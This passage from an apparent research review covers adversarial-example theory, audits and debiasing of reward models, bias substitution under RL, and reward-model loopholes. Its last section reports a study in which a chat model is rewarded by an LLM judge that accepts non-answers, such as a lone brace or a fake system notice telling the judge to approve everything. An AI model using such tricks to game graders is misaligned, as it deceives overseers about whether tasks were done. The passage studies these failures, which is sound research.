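A robust classifier is not the only kind that gets ordinary inputs right. Take 10,000 dimensions and 100 clusters, half with each label, and ignore the noise within clusters. Every center then has length 100. One simple classifier gives an input x the score

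f(x) = Σ y_j · ⟨μ_j, x⟩ / d,

where μ_j is the center of cluster j, y_j is its label, and ⟨μ_j, x⟩ is the dot product, which measures how far x extends along μ_j. The center of a positive cluster scores 1. Now suppose an attacker subtracts one hundredth of every positive center from the input and adds one hundredth of every negative center. Each of these 100 changes lowers the score by 0.01, so together they bring it to zero. Each change has length 1 and they are at right angles, so their combined length is only √100, or 10.

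Frei and colleagues also construct a robust network, in which each cluster has its own neuron with a threshold high enough that only inputs near that cluster activate it. Small changes along the other 99 centers then have no effect, and turning off the active neuron takes a change of length 50.

Gradient training doesn't find this robust network. Frei and colleagues prove this for two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The proof starts from a known result. Once the average training loss is below 1/n, where n is the number of examples, the direction of the weight vector θ converges to one that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions of the problem

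minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i · f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

Under these conditions, each neuron's weights are a weighted sum of the training examples that activate it. Frei and colleagues show that the total weight on each cluster is of the same order of magnitude, so the network represents every cluster and classifies new examples correctly. For the same reason, its output responds to changes along all k cluster centers at once, as the simple classifier's output does. An attacker can therefore flip the classification of nearly every test example with a perturbation proportional to Σ y_j · μ_j, with a length of order √(d/k), by subtracting it from positive examples and adding it to negative ones.

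The perturbation depends only on the data, so the same one works on every network that training could produce in this setting. The model thus reproduces universal perturbations and transfer between networks. The result holds for any number of neurons, so widening the network would not prevent the attack.

A network can maximize a margin and still be fragile because the margin in this problem is relative to the size of the weights, whereas robustness concerns distance in the input. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022), an earlier proof for nearly orthogonal training points, found that the two properties do not align in nonlinear networks and can even conflict.

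### How training merges the clusters

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, attribute the merging to early training. When the initial weights are very small, neurons first rotate toward certain directions and only later grow. Because a ReLU neuron is either on or off for a given example, all the examples that turn it on affect its direction with equal strength. An example pulls the neuron toward itself if the neuron's output counts toward that example's class, and pushes it away otherwise. A neuron whose output counts toward the positive class tends to end up pointing at the average of the positive clusters.

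Min and Vidal conjectured that training ends with a network equivalent to two neurons, one for each class average. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this by following gradient descent step by step. They fixed the output weights and assumed exactly orthogonal centers, a small learning rate and small initial weights. After on the order of 1/η steps, where η is the learning rate, each positive neuron's weights are close to an equally weighted sum of the positive centers, and the same holds for the negative neurons and centers. The network's accuracy is then nearly perfect on ordinary inputs and nearly zero under attacks of length on the order of √(d/k).

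The proof also requires the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of clusters, which is far from realistic. In Li and colleagues' simulation, the effect appeared with 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, which suggests that it does not need so many dimensions. They also merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and retrained the last two layers of a ResNet-18. Each neuron's weights aligned about equally with all five classes in its group. The earlier layers had already been trained on CIFAR-10, so the inputs to the retrained layers were probably more neatly clustered than raw images are.

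Feature averaging is a form of simplicity bias in both the linear and the low-dimensional senses, because the network uses two directions in place of k. Unlike the networks trained on stacked digits and photographs, which ignored the complex feature altogether, this network uses every feature but loses the distinctions between them, and the attack exploits that loss.

### When training yields robustness instead

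Changing the activation function can reverse the outcome. Min and Vidal raised the ReLU's output to a power p and rescaled it by the size of the neuron's weights. Each example then pulls on a neuron in proportion to the cosine of the angle between them, raised to the power p − 1. Suppose a neuron has a cosine of 0.6 with one cluster and 0.3 with another. With an ordinary ReLU, both clusters pull equally. With p = 3, the nearer cluster pulls four times as hard and draws the neuron even closer, so the neuron tends to specialize in that cluster.

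If the cluster centers have length 1, the averaged classifier fails at a perturbation length of about 1/√k, where k is the number of clusters. The specialized classifier fails at about 0.71 regardless of k, and since this is half the distance between two centers, no classifier could do much better. The specialized outcome was partly a conjecture in 2024. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) then proved that gradient flow with this activation function finds an optimally robust classifier for such data without adversarial training.

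The benefit extends to real images, though perhaps not for the reason the theory gives. In their 2024 experiments, Min and Vidal trained networks to tell even digits from odd ones, with each digit forming a natural cluster. Raising p increased robustness and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary images, but the neurons did not specialize in individual digits. Raising p also increased robustness when the task was to name the digit, where the labels already separate the clusters. Higher powers seem to keep a network's internal features more varied, which Min and Vidal suspect explains the gain. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, look for similar cluster structure inside pretrained networks, aiming to guarantee robustness.

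Training with more detailed labels is another remedy. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict which of the k clusters an input came from, then added up the probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracted those of the negative ones. They prove that each neuron aligns with a single cluster center and that the resulting two-class classifier withstands perturbations with a length of order √d. ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were also more robust on the same two-class task when trained with ten labels instead of two.

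Detailed labels alone do not guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues construct a network that predicts the clusters almost perfectly but fails under the same small attack, because each of its neurons responds to its own cluster plus the sum of all clusters in its class. Gradient descent does not reach this solution. With detailed labels, it keeps separate the features that it merges when the labels don't distinguish them.

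### Interference between overlapping features

Superposition starts from a shortage of room. A space of m dimensions holds at most m directions at right angles to one another, so a network that represents more than m features must let some of their directions overlap. Suppose feature i has direction v_i, of length 1, and is active at strength a_i. The activation vector h is the sum of a_i · v_i over all features, and measuring feature j along its own direction gives

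⟨v_j, h⟩ = a_j + Σ a_i · ⟨v_j, v_i⟩,

where the sum covers all other features. This sum is called interference. On ordinary inputs most features are inactive, so interference is small, and a network can learn thresholds that filter much of it out. An attacker can instead activate many features together in combinations that natural inputs never produce.

Suppose 400 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, positively or negatively. The attacker changes each one by 0.05, choosing the signs so that all the contributions to the target have the same sign. The target's measured value moves by 400 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 2. The combined length of the 400 changes is 1, and a change of the same length to the target feature alone would move its measured value by only 1.

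Many networks have more outputs than dimensions to read them from. Stevinson and colleagues point out that ResNet-18 sorts images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes using 512 dimensions, and that the language model Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 possible tokens using 4,096.

### A bottleneck with a known optimal attack

To test whether attacks exploit interference, Stevinson and colleagues built a task in which the correct answer can always be computed. Each input lists pieces of evidence for k classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the input x into an m-dimensional vector h = W_e · x, then scores each class c by the dot product of h with a vector w_c. After any perturbation, the researchers could add up the evidence again to check whether the correct class had changed.

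The best attack follows from a short calculation. Changing the input by δ raises the score of a target class t relative to the source class s by

(w_t − w_s)ᵀ · W_e · δ.

For a given length of δ, this is largest when δ points in the direction W_eᵀ · (w_t − w_s). Each piece of evidence, including evidence for unrelated classes, therefore changes in proportion to the overlap between its internal direction and the difference between the two class vectors.

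One of their examples has three classes in two dimensions. Class A has the direction (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (0.71, −0.71), and the input contains one unit of evidence for B and none for the others. The optimal attack toward A changes the evidence for A, B and C in the ratio 1 : −1 : 1.41, so the largest change is to C, which is neither the source nor the target. When the evidence reaches 0.25 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.35 for C, the network scores A and B equally. A slightly larger change makes it answer A, although B still has by far the most evidence. If C's direction were (0.71, 0.71), the optimal attack from B to A would not change the evidence for C. Both arrangements fit three classes into two dimensions, so the amount of compression does not determine the attack.

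Stevinson and colleagues compared the formula with perturbations found by projected gradient descent. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, while the similarity for random directions was about zero. But in a linear network, the gradient of the loss is W_eᵀ times a combination of differences between class vectors, so a gradient search should find something close to the formula whether or not features overlap. A search that used no gradients reached a similarity of 0.55 in the largest network.

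Experiments that varied the overlap provide better evidence. When the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned orthogonal directions and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one. With two dimensions, raising the number of classes from two to eight cut accuracy under attack from 98.7 to 11.1 percent. With five dimensions, raising it from 5 to 20 cut accuracy from 92.0 to 33.5 percent. More classes also make the task harder, so these last comparisons do not fully isolate the effect of overlap. In another test, the researchers forced one class's direction to stay orthogonal to all the others, and attacks between the remaining classes did not change the network's evidence for that class.

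The same geometry explains when attacks transfer. Rotating all of a network's internal directions together preserves their overlaps, so two networks that differ only by a rotation have the same optimal attack. Stevinson and colleagues varied how similarly separately trained networks arranged their features by changing which inputs tended to be active together. Correlated inputs leave a network fewer good ways to arrange its features. When inputs were independent, the networks arranged their features differently and 5 percent of attacks transferred. Correlating the inputs in pairs raised the rate to 33 percent, and correlating them across all classes raised it to 98 percent.

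### Tests on image classifiers

Nobody has a list of the features inside a real image classifier, so Stevinson and colleagues studied the last layer, where each class has a known vector. They trained vision transformers with a bottleneck just before that layer and measured how strongly each successful attack pushed the image toward every class. They compared these effects with those predicted from the overlaps between class vectors, leaving out the source and target classes, whose effects are predictable anyway. An attack that turned a truck into a car, for instance, also raised the score for ship and lowered the score for horse.

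On CIFAR-10, the average correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with a two-dimensional bottleneck and 0.16 with ten dimensions. On CIFAR-100, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Part of the 0.89 correlation is unavoidable, because any movement in a two-dimensional space must change most of the ten scores together. But a similar pattern appeared without a bottleneck. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Two other architectures also showed higher correlations with tighter bottlenecks.

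These results show that overlap affects which classes an attack disturbs, but not that overlap is why the attack succeeds, and one of the controls suggests otherwise. Widening the bottleneck from two dimensions to ten reduced the average overlap between class vectors in the last layer from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5 to 13.8 percent. Accuracy on images with blur, noise and similar damage rose from 50.2 to 77.2 percent over the same range. Stevinson and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that adversarial weakness is not just due to a lack of capacity. Interference in earlier layers, which the experiment did not control, may explain why the network remained vulnerable.

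The explanation of transfer doesn't cover all networks. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 arranged their class vectors similarly from run to run, with similar classes such as cats and dogs close together. When training started from a transformer pretrained on millions of other images, accuracy approached 100 percent and the classes ended up equally spaced, in an order that varied randomly between runs. Any attacks that transfer between these pretrained networks must depend on something other than a shared arrangement of classes in the last layer.

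### Is superposition the main cause?

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the stronger claim that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. These networks can store more features when each is rarely active, because the features seldom interfere. Gorton and Lewis varied how often features were active, which changed the number stored per dimension. Vulnerability generally rose with that number. The main exception was that vulnerability dipped when features shared a dimension in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The arrangement of features therefore matters as well as their number, as it did in the three-class example.

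They also tested the reverse direction and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension in these small networks. In the pair of networks they examined closely, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

Gorton and Lewis's evidence from real networks is less direct. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the activations of ImageNet networks trained to resist attacks of different sizes. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which would make sense if those networks had less superposition. Attacks also activated more features. In the last stage of a ResNet-18, clean images activated an average of 126 autoencoder features, compared with 351 for images attacked by projected gradient descent and 128 for images attacked by the single-step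 fast gradient sign method. If every attack had to activate many interfering features, the single-step method should have produced a larger increase in that stage, although it did activate noticeably more features in earlier layers.

In a review of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain why such results fall short of the stronger claim. Reconstruction error is an indirect measure of superposition, and Gorton and Lewis did not rule out other reasons why it might fall. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gets a different result by estimating the number of features from how evenly activity is spread across an autoencoder's features. By this measure, adversarial training can increase the number of features when the task is easy for the network's size, and reduces it when the task is hard. Shi and colleagues also note that the formula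 for the optimal attack holds for any linear network of this form, so it cannot show that superposition causes the weakness. They conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is unresolved whether the mechanism is necessary or common in deep networks.

The proofs about feature averaging show that superposition is not necessary for a network to be fragile. Their clusters are orthogonal, or nearly so, in a space with more than enough dimensions to keep them separate, yet the trained networks are still fragile. Stevinson and colleagues do not claim that superposition is necessary. They expect attacks to find whichever weakness needs the smallest change, which may be superposition in networks short of capacity and something else in others.

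### One direction inside, many changes outside

Both mechanisms support the attack claim if "simple" describes directions inside the network. With feature averaging, the vulnerable direction is the difference between the two class averages, weighted by the number of clusters in each class. In the linear bottleneck, it is the difference between two class vectors. Someone who knows the data or the weights can compute either direction before running an attack. In the input, however, the same attack consists of many small changes to features that may be unrelated to either class.

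Feature averaging even meets the strict version of the claim, that a classifier fails along the simple direction before any other. Min and Vidal show that the averaged classifier withstands every perturbation slightly shorter than 1/√k, so no other attack succeeds with a much smaller change. Real image networks do not meet this version, because the universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found are much longer than the change usually needed to fool the network on a single image. Averaging across classes may contribute to the weakness that images share, but it cannot explain why these smaller changes work.

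The two mechanisms also have different remedies. If training has merged features that the network had room to keep apart, more detailed labels or a different activation function can help, but extra width does not. If features overlap because the network lacks room, extra dimensions should help, but labels that add more classes to distinguish in the same space could make the problem worse. A network may have both problems. Robustness improved in the experiments that used ten labels instead of two, which suggests that merging was the larger problem in those networks.

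## Audits of reward models: simple biases, complex biases and what removal does

Researchers look for flaws in a reward model by giving it answers that differ in one attribute, such as length, but not in correctness. These audits find several biases even in the best recent models. Some of these biases are simple in the sense that a developer can remove them by subtracting a single direction from the model's activations. That does not show that a policy would exploit them first, and removing one bias can make a policy worse in another way.

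### Holding correctness fixed

In ordinary preference data, longer answers may also be better, so a correlation between length and reward does not prove that a reward model is biased. An audit separates length from quality by using answers that the researchers already know to be right or wrong. *One Bias After Another* audits five reward models. Three are recent models from Skywork, one of which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The fourth is a recent model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and the fifth is an older OpenAssistant model built on the language model DeBERTa.

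For the length test, a language model wrote an incorrect answer (184 words on average) and a correct answer (171 words) to each of several grade-school math problems. It then rewrote the correct answers to average 477 words. An unbiased reward model should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is the original or the verbose version. The table shows how often each model did so for both versions, and for the verbose version after the researchers removed a "length direction" from the model's activations.

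| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Verbose, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Ai2 Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model did no better than guessing unless the correct answer was much longer. The four newer models had the opposite bias and often scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

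The newer models penalize length in some tests, but on RewardBench 2, which covers many kinds of prompts, their scores rose with length (rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47). Answer quality also varies on this benchmark, so some long answers may deserve their higher scores. A reward model can therefore appear to favor or penalize length depending on what the test holds fixed.

The uncertainty test compared plainly stated answers with the same answers prefaced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A reward model should score a correct answer above a wrong one in either form. Hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The loss ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. When both answers were wrong, the models usually scored the confident one higher.

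The researchers tested for position bias by moving the correct option to different places in a list. DeBERTa favored the last option, and the newer models favored the first option over the last. On multiple-choice math questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions ranged from 7.6 to 27.7 points.

For the agreement test, the researchers added a user's suggested answer to questions that the reward model had answered correctly without one. When the suggestion was wrong, the models scored agreement with it above the correct answer in 24 to 63 percent of cases.

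The test for model style measures the correlation between a text's reward and how much more probable the text is under one language model than under nine others. The average absolute correlation was about 0.1, but it reached 0.37 for the smallest Skywork reward model and texts typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Part of that correlation may reflect quality instead of style, because the test does not hold correctness fixed and all five reward models gave higher scores to texts typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

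### Subtracting a direction

The researchers computed each bias direction from the reward model's activations at the last token, just before the final step that turns them into a score. For length, they averaged the activations over verbose correct answers, subtracted the average over concise correct answers, and scaled the difference to length one. If p is this direction and h is the activation vector for some answer, the edited vector is

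h′ = h − α · (p · h) · p.

With α = 1, the edit removes everything in the activations h that lies along the direction p. Suppose h has two components, p is (1, 0), and the score is 0.5 times the first component plus the second. A verbose answer with activations (3, 1) scores 2.5, and a concise one with activations (1, 1.5) scores 2.0. After the edit they score 1.0 and 1.5, so the concise answer now scores higher. If the first component also carried information about correctness, the edit would remove that too.

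Removing the length direction closed most of the gap for three of the newer models but less than a third of it for Skywork's Llama model. Removing the uncertainty direction worked better, cutting the accuracy lost to hedging to less than 2 points in every newer model. Removing the position direction had uneven results. On the math questions, it cut DeBERTa's standard deviation across positions from 27.7 to 4.3 points but left Skywork's Llama model at about 7.6. None of these edits did much harm to general ability, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed within a point of its original 70.1 percent.

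Removing the length direction raised average accuracy only slightly, from 62.1 to 62.8 percent, when each reward model chose the best of 64 answers to new math problems. DeBERTa gained 3.6 points, and no other model changed by more than 0.2 points.

The bias toward agreeing with the user was hard to remove. On one benchmark, removing the agreement direction cut the rate at which Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted wrong suggestions from 36.5 to 16.0 percent. But it also cut the rate at which the model accepted correct suggestions on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, from 57.0 to 16.8 percent. For the Ai2 model on math questions, removing the direction made both rates worse. *One Bias After Another* therefore classifies length, uncertainty and position as low-complexity biases, and agreement and model style as high-complexity ones.

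### Is agreement a complex feature?

This classification mixes two properties of a feature, the number of directions it occupies and whether those directions also carry useful information. The results for agreement mostly concern the second. An answer that repeats the user's suggestion is easy to recognize, and a single direction may well represent it. But agreement is appropriate when the user is right, so removing it discards useful information along with the bias.

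A further test in the paper supports this reading. The researchers trained linear classifiers on the activations to separate two kinds of examples, then removed the direction each classifier had used and trained new ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, separability for length fell from between 0.84 and 1.00 to between 0.51 and 0.77. For agreement, the classifiers had to separate agreement with a correct claim from agreement with a wrong one, and separability was between 0.49 and 0.77 even before removal. The researchers infer that both kinds of agreement share a direction, which suggests that agreement itself is simple but hard to sort into good and bad.

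The evidence that style is a complex bias is weak. The same test does not clearly distinguish style from position. Separability started between 0.66 and 0.85 for style and between 0.64 and 0.94 for position, and removing one direction brought both close to chance. The researchers also never tried to correct the rewards by projecting out a style direction.

Even a bias that can be removed can share its direction with useful information. In another test, the researchers appended a low, medium or high confidence rating to each answer and measured the correlation between the rating that received the highest reward and the answer's correctness. Removing the confidence directions completely raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's larger Qwen model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork's Llama model. With α = 0.5, the Llama model's correlation stayed at 0.35.

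### Switching off formatting features

Whether a bias looks removable also depends on the method used to remove it. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the preference for Markdown formatting, such as bold text and lists. They made 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one formatted and one plain, and ran them through sparse autoencoders. They chose the ten autoencoder features that responded most strongly and consistently to formatting, and set them to zero whenever the reward model scored a text.

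They tested six Llama-based reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies style and correctness separately. When a well-formatted wrong answer competed with a plain correct one, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points. When the correct answer had the better formatting, accuracy fell by 5.1 points, as expected if the models had been using formatting as a shortcut. When the formatting was equal, accuracy fell by 1.0 point.

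Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations at each layer. Average accuracy fell to between 47.6 and 59.5 percent, where guessing would give 50. They conclude that effective debiasing requires splitting activations into sparse features, but the comparison doesn't establish this. They subtracted the same vector from every text, whereas the projection in *One Bias After Another* removes more from texts that extend further along the bias direction, and acts only at the last layer. In a purely linear network, subtracting a fixed vector would shift all scores equally and leave the rankings unchanged, so the damage must come from how the later, nonlinear layers respond to the altered activations. A projection might have removed the formatting bias without this damage, but nobody has tested it on these models.

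Features also had different effects in different reward models. When Sun and colleagues took the features they had found in a Skywork model and switched them off in Ai2's Tulu model, accuracy on the hard comparisons rose from 33.9 to 62.3 percent, but overall accuracy fell from 66.5 to 60.0 percent.

### Removal and exploitation are different tests

A policy does not necessarily start by exploiting the biases that one linear edit can remove. Audits compare texts that researchers have prepared, so they do not measure how often a policy would write such texts. If a policy already states every answer directly, a penalty on hedging gives it nothing to exploit, however simple the penalty is. A bias toward agreeing with the user is hard to remove from a reward model without doing harm, but a policy needs no skill to agree. Ranking biases by how simple they are to remove can therefore give the opposite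 order from ranking them by how simple they are to exploit.

*One Bias After Another* selects among finished answers rather than training a policy, so it does not settle the exploit claim. Its evidence is relevant to the training claim because it shows that reward models rely on crude attributes.

### Bias substitution

After a bias is removed from a reward model, training still pushes the policy to raise its reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* studies policies trained on a reward model that a developer has edited to rely less on one feature. It compares such a policy with the one the original reward model would have produced under the same KL penalty.

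The comparison uses two measurements. One is the change in average true reward. The other is the change in the average of every spurious feature except the one the developer targeted. A feature counts as spurious here if it provides no further information about the true reward once the prompt and the other features are known. Together, the two measurements define six outcomes:

| True reward | No other spurious feature moves | Another spurious feature moves |
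|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Bias substitution thus means that another spurious feature has increased or decreased and the true reward has not risen. The second feature need not have caused the loss of true reward.

### Why an audit cannot tell removal from relocation

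*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score on a fixed set of audited answers can always distinguish these outcomes. For example, suppose answers have three features (length, confidence and quality), each with variance 1. The proxy is their sum, while the true reward is quality alone. In the audit set, the features are uncorrelated.

The developer fits a linear regression of the proxy on the three features, finds a coefficient of 1 for length, and subtracts length from the proxy. On the audit set, the edited reward no longer depends on length, and its coefficients for confidence and quality are unchanged. This result is guaranteed because the developer calculated the edit from the same data.

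What the policy does depends on how the features go together in its own answers. If they are Gaussian, the average of each shifts by the pressure t times its covariance with the proxy, as in the models of reweighting. Deleting length from the proxy therefore changes the average of every other feature by −t times that feature's covariance with length. With t = 1, four different starting policies give four outcomes:

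| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit set, the proxy, the edit and the true reward are the same in every row, so ranking accuracy, win rate and any other audit score are the same too. Knowing the true reward of every audited answer would not help, because it would not reveal how length varies with confidence and quality in the policy's answers. In the row labeled harmful substitution, the policy becomes less confident. If length and confidence were negatively correlated, the edit would raise confidence, which is closer to what the label suggests.

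The theorem shows only that some cases are indistinguishable to an audit. It also assumes that the audit set differs from the starting policy's answers. A developer who audits answers from the starting policy and knows the KL penalty can estimate what training will do by reweighting those answers by the exponential of t times the reward. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers that the starting policy rarely writes.

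In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) compared a length penalty with an edit that fixes certain neurons at their median values. The edited neurons were those whose activity tracks length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text. Both methods raised the RewardBench accuracy of a reward model with 2 billion parameters from 88.96 to 89.13 percent. They then used each version of the reward model to label preferences for training a Llama chat model. On AlpacaEval, the chat model won 40.2 percent of comparisons when trained with the length penalty and 50.1 percent with the neuron edit. After an adjustment for length, the length penalty did better, with 44.5 percent against 41.9 percent. The two versions of the reward model had the same overall audit score but produced clearly different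 policies, although a breakdown of the audit by answer length did distinguish them.

### What evidence is enough

A second theorem in *Reward Bias Substitution* states that an evaluation can distinguish the outcomes if it includes answers from both the policy trained with the original reward and the policy trained with the edited reward. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the outcomes depend only on averages over those answers. Measuring the averages is difficult in practice because an evaluator needs a trustworthy measure of true reward and a list of the spurious features that might change. The resulting certificate covers only the features on that list.

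The paper recommends testing an edited reward model with best-of-N selection or a short reinforcement learning run, starting from at least two different models. Developers should report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness, along with the scale of the rewards before and after the edit. Doubling all rewards affects a policy in the same way as halving the coefficient on the KL penalty, without changing how the reward model ranks responses. An edit that alters the scale can therefore change other features of the responses just by changing the optimization pressure.

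An edit can also appear to remove a bias by one audit statistic but not by another. The researchers retested a published method that estimates the relationship between length and reward across many prompts and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, the method reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled answers to all prompts. But best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts all four newer reward models penalized length after the edit. For three of them, the correlation was stronger than before. On math problems, one model's best-of-64 accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

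### A length penalty with side effects

The main experiment used GRPO to train the chat model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork's Llama reward model. The researchers subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and did four training runs of 600 steps at each setting. The table compares the averages for λ = 0 and λ = 8.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
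|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change beyond statistical error, and neither did the rate at which the model abandoned an answer under pressure from the user. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the levels of the original chat model. The penalty therefore caused the changes, which count as harmful bias substitution under the paper's definition.

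It is less certain how the length penalty raised stated confidence and lowered accuracy. The researchers' explanation is that reward models favor confident answers, so when optimization can no longer increase length, it increases confidence instead. But hedging adds words, so a length penalty discourages it even if the reward model has no preference about confidence. A run with the length penalty and no reward model would help separate these explanations. The 15-point drop on TriviaQA is also large compared with the 0.04 rise in stated confidence, so shorter answers might have reduced accuracy in some other way, for example by leaving less room to work toward an answer.

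The penalty may also have overcorrected. The researchers chose λ in advance instead of fitting it to the reward model's reliance on length. In the audit with math problems, this reward model already gave verbose correct answers too little credit, so on similar prompts the penalty adds to an existing preference for brevity. The experiment is good evidence that a common remedy can do hidden damage, but weaker evidence about what happens when a developer removes only the existing bias.

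### Thirty published mitigations

*Reward Bias Substitution* also surveys 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning. In five of them, true reward fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the drop appeared only when the researchers retested the methods. One of those two is the projection method from *One Bias After Another*, which three of the same researchers helped develop. The method improved results for four of the five reward models and worsened them for the Ai2 model.

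Twelve other works trained or selected with the edited reward and reported an improvement, but did not list other spurious features and report how they changed. The remaining thirteen did not measure true reward on the policy's answers. None of the 30 works measured the policy's confidence, which a length penalty is especially likely to change. Many of these methods may have worked, but the published results cannot rule out that the policy shifted to exploiting other features.

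### The next simplest flaw or the most correlated one

The linear model predicts that when a developer removes the length bias, each other feature moves in proportion to its covariance with length, whatever its complexity. This differs from what one might expect if pressure exploits simple flaws first, which is that it would move to the next simplest flaw.

The feature most affected by removing a bias from the proxy may not be the largest remaining problem. Suppose the proxy is length plus 0.2 times confidence plus 0.6 times a tendency to invent citations, each with variance 1. Length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5, and invented citations are uncorrelated with both. At t = 1, training on this proxy changes average confidence by 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 and average invented citations by 0.6. If the developer deletes length from the proxy before training, the changes are 0.2 and 0.6. Invented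 citations are still the more heavily exploited flaw, but an evaluator who looks only for side effects of the edit would miss them, because the edit shifts only confidence, by 0.5.

Simplicity could matter more if the developer retrains the reward model instead of editing it. An edit doesn't change how much the model relies on other features. Retraining on data in which length no longer predicts preference can change which features the model relies on, and the experiments with planted features suggest that it would often learn another easy one. Shah and colleagues' networks, for example, learned the banded features only after the linear one was removed. The next flaw might then be the next most available feature, regardless of how strongly it correlates with length.

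The length-penalty experiment does not distinguish between these views, because confidence fits both. Expressed uncertainty is one of the biases that a linear edit removes, so confidence could be the next simplest flaw, but it is also linked to length because hedging adds words. The sycophancy result is only limited evidence against the view that pressure moves to whatever correlates with brevity. In 14,375 replies by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, replies that endorsed the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for model and prompt. If that view were right, the length penalty should have increased sycophancy, but no detectable increase occurred. However, those replies came from other models, and endorsing someone's conduct is different from giving up a factual answer under pressure.

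A decisive experiment would track two flaws besides length bias, one simple but uncorrelated with length and one complex but closely correlated with it. Researchers would measure both correlations in the starting policy's answers, match the two flaws in variance and in their weight in the reward, and then remove the reward model's reliance on length. If the complex flaw changed more, correlation with length would predict which flaw optimization exploits better than simplicity does.

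## Reinforcement learning runs with known loopholes

In several experiments, researchers have trained policies on rewards with known loopholes. In the most direct test of what a policy exploits first, the policy nearly always began with the loophole that had the highest exposure. Exposure is the rate at which the starting policy produces a flawed answer, multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts that answer. How easily the policy produces a flaw therefore matters, but only in combination with how often the judge accepts it. None of these experiments varies an exploit's complexity while holding both rates fixed, so we can't tell from them whether simplicity has its own effect.

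### Fourteen ways to fool a judge

Lyu and colleagues trained a small chat model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on math problems whose answers are whole numbers. The only reward came from a judge, a language model that compares the chat model's answer with the correct one and accepts or rejects it. Such judges sometimes accept text that contains no answer. The study covers 14 such patterns, including a lone "{", the word "True", the opener "Thought process:", a fake system notice telling the judge to approve everything, and a claim that advanced algorithms have confirmed the answer.

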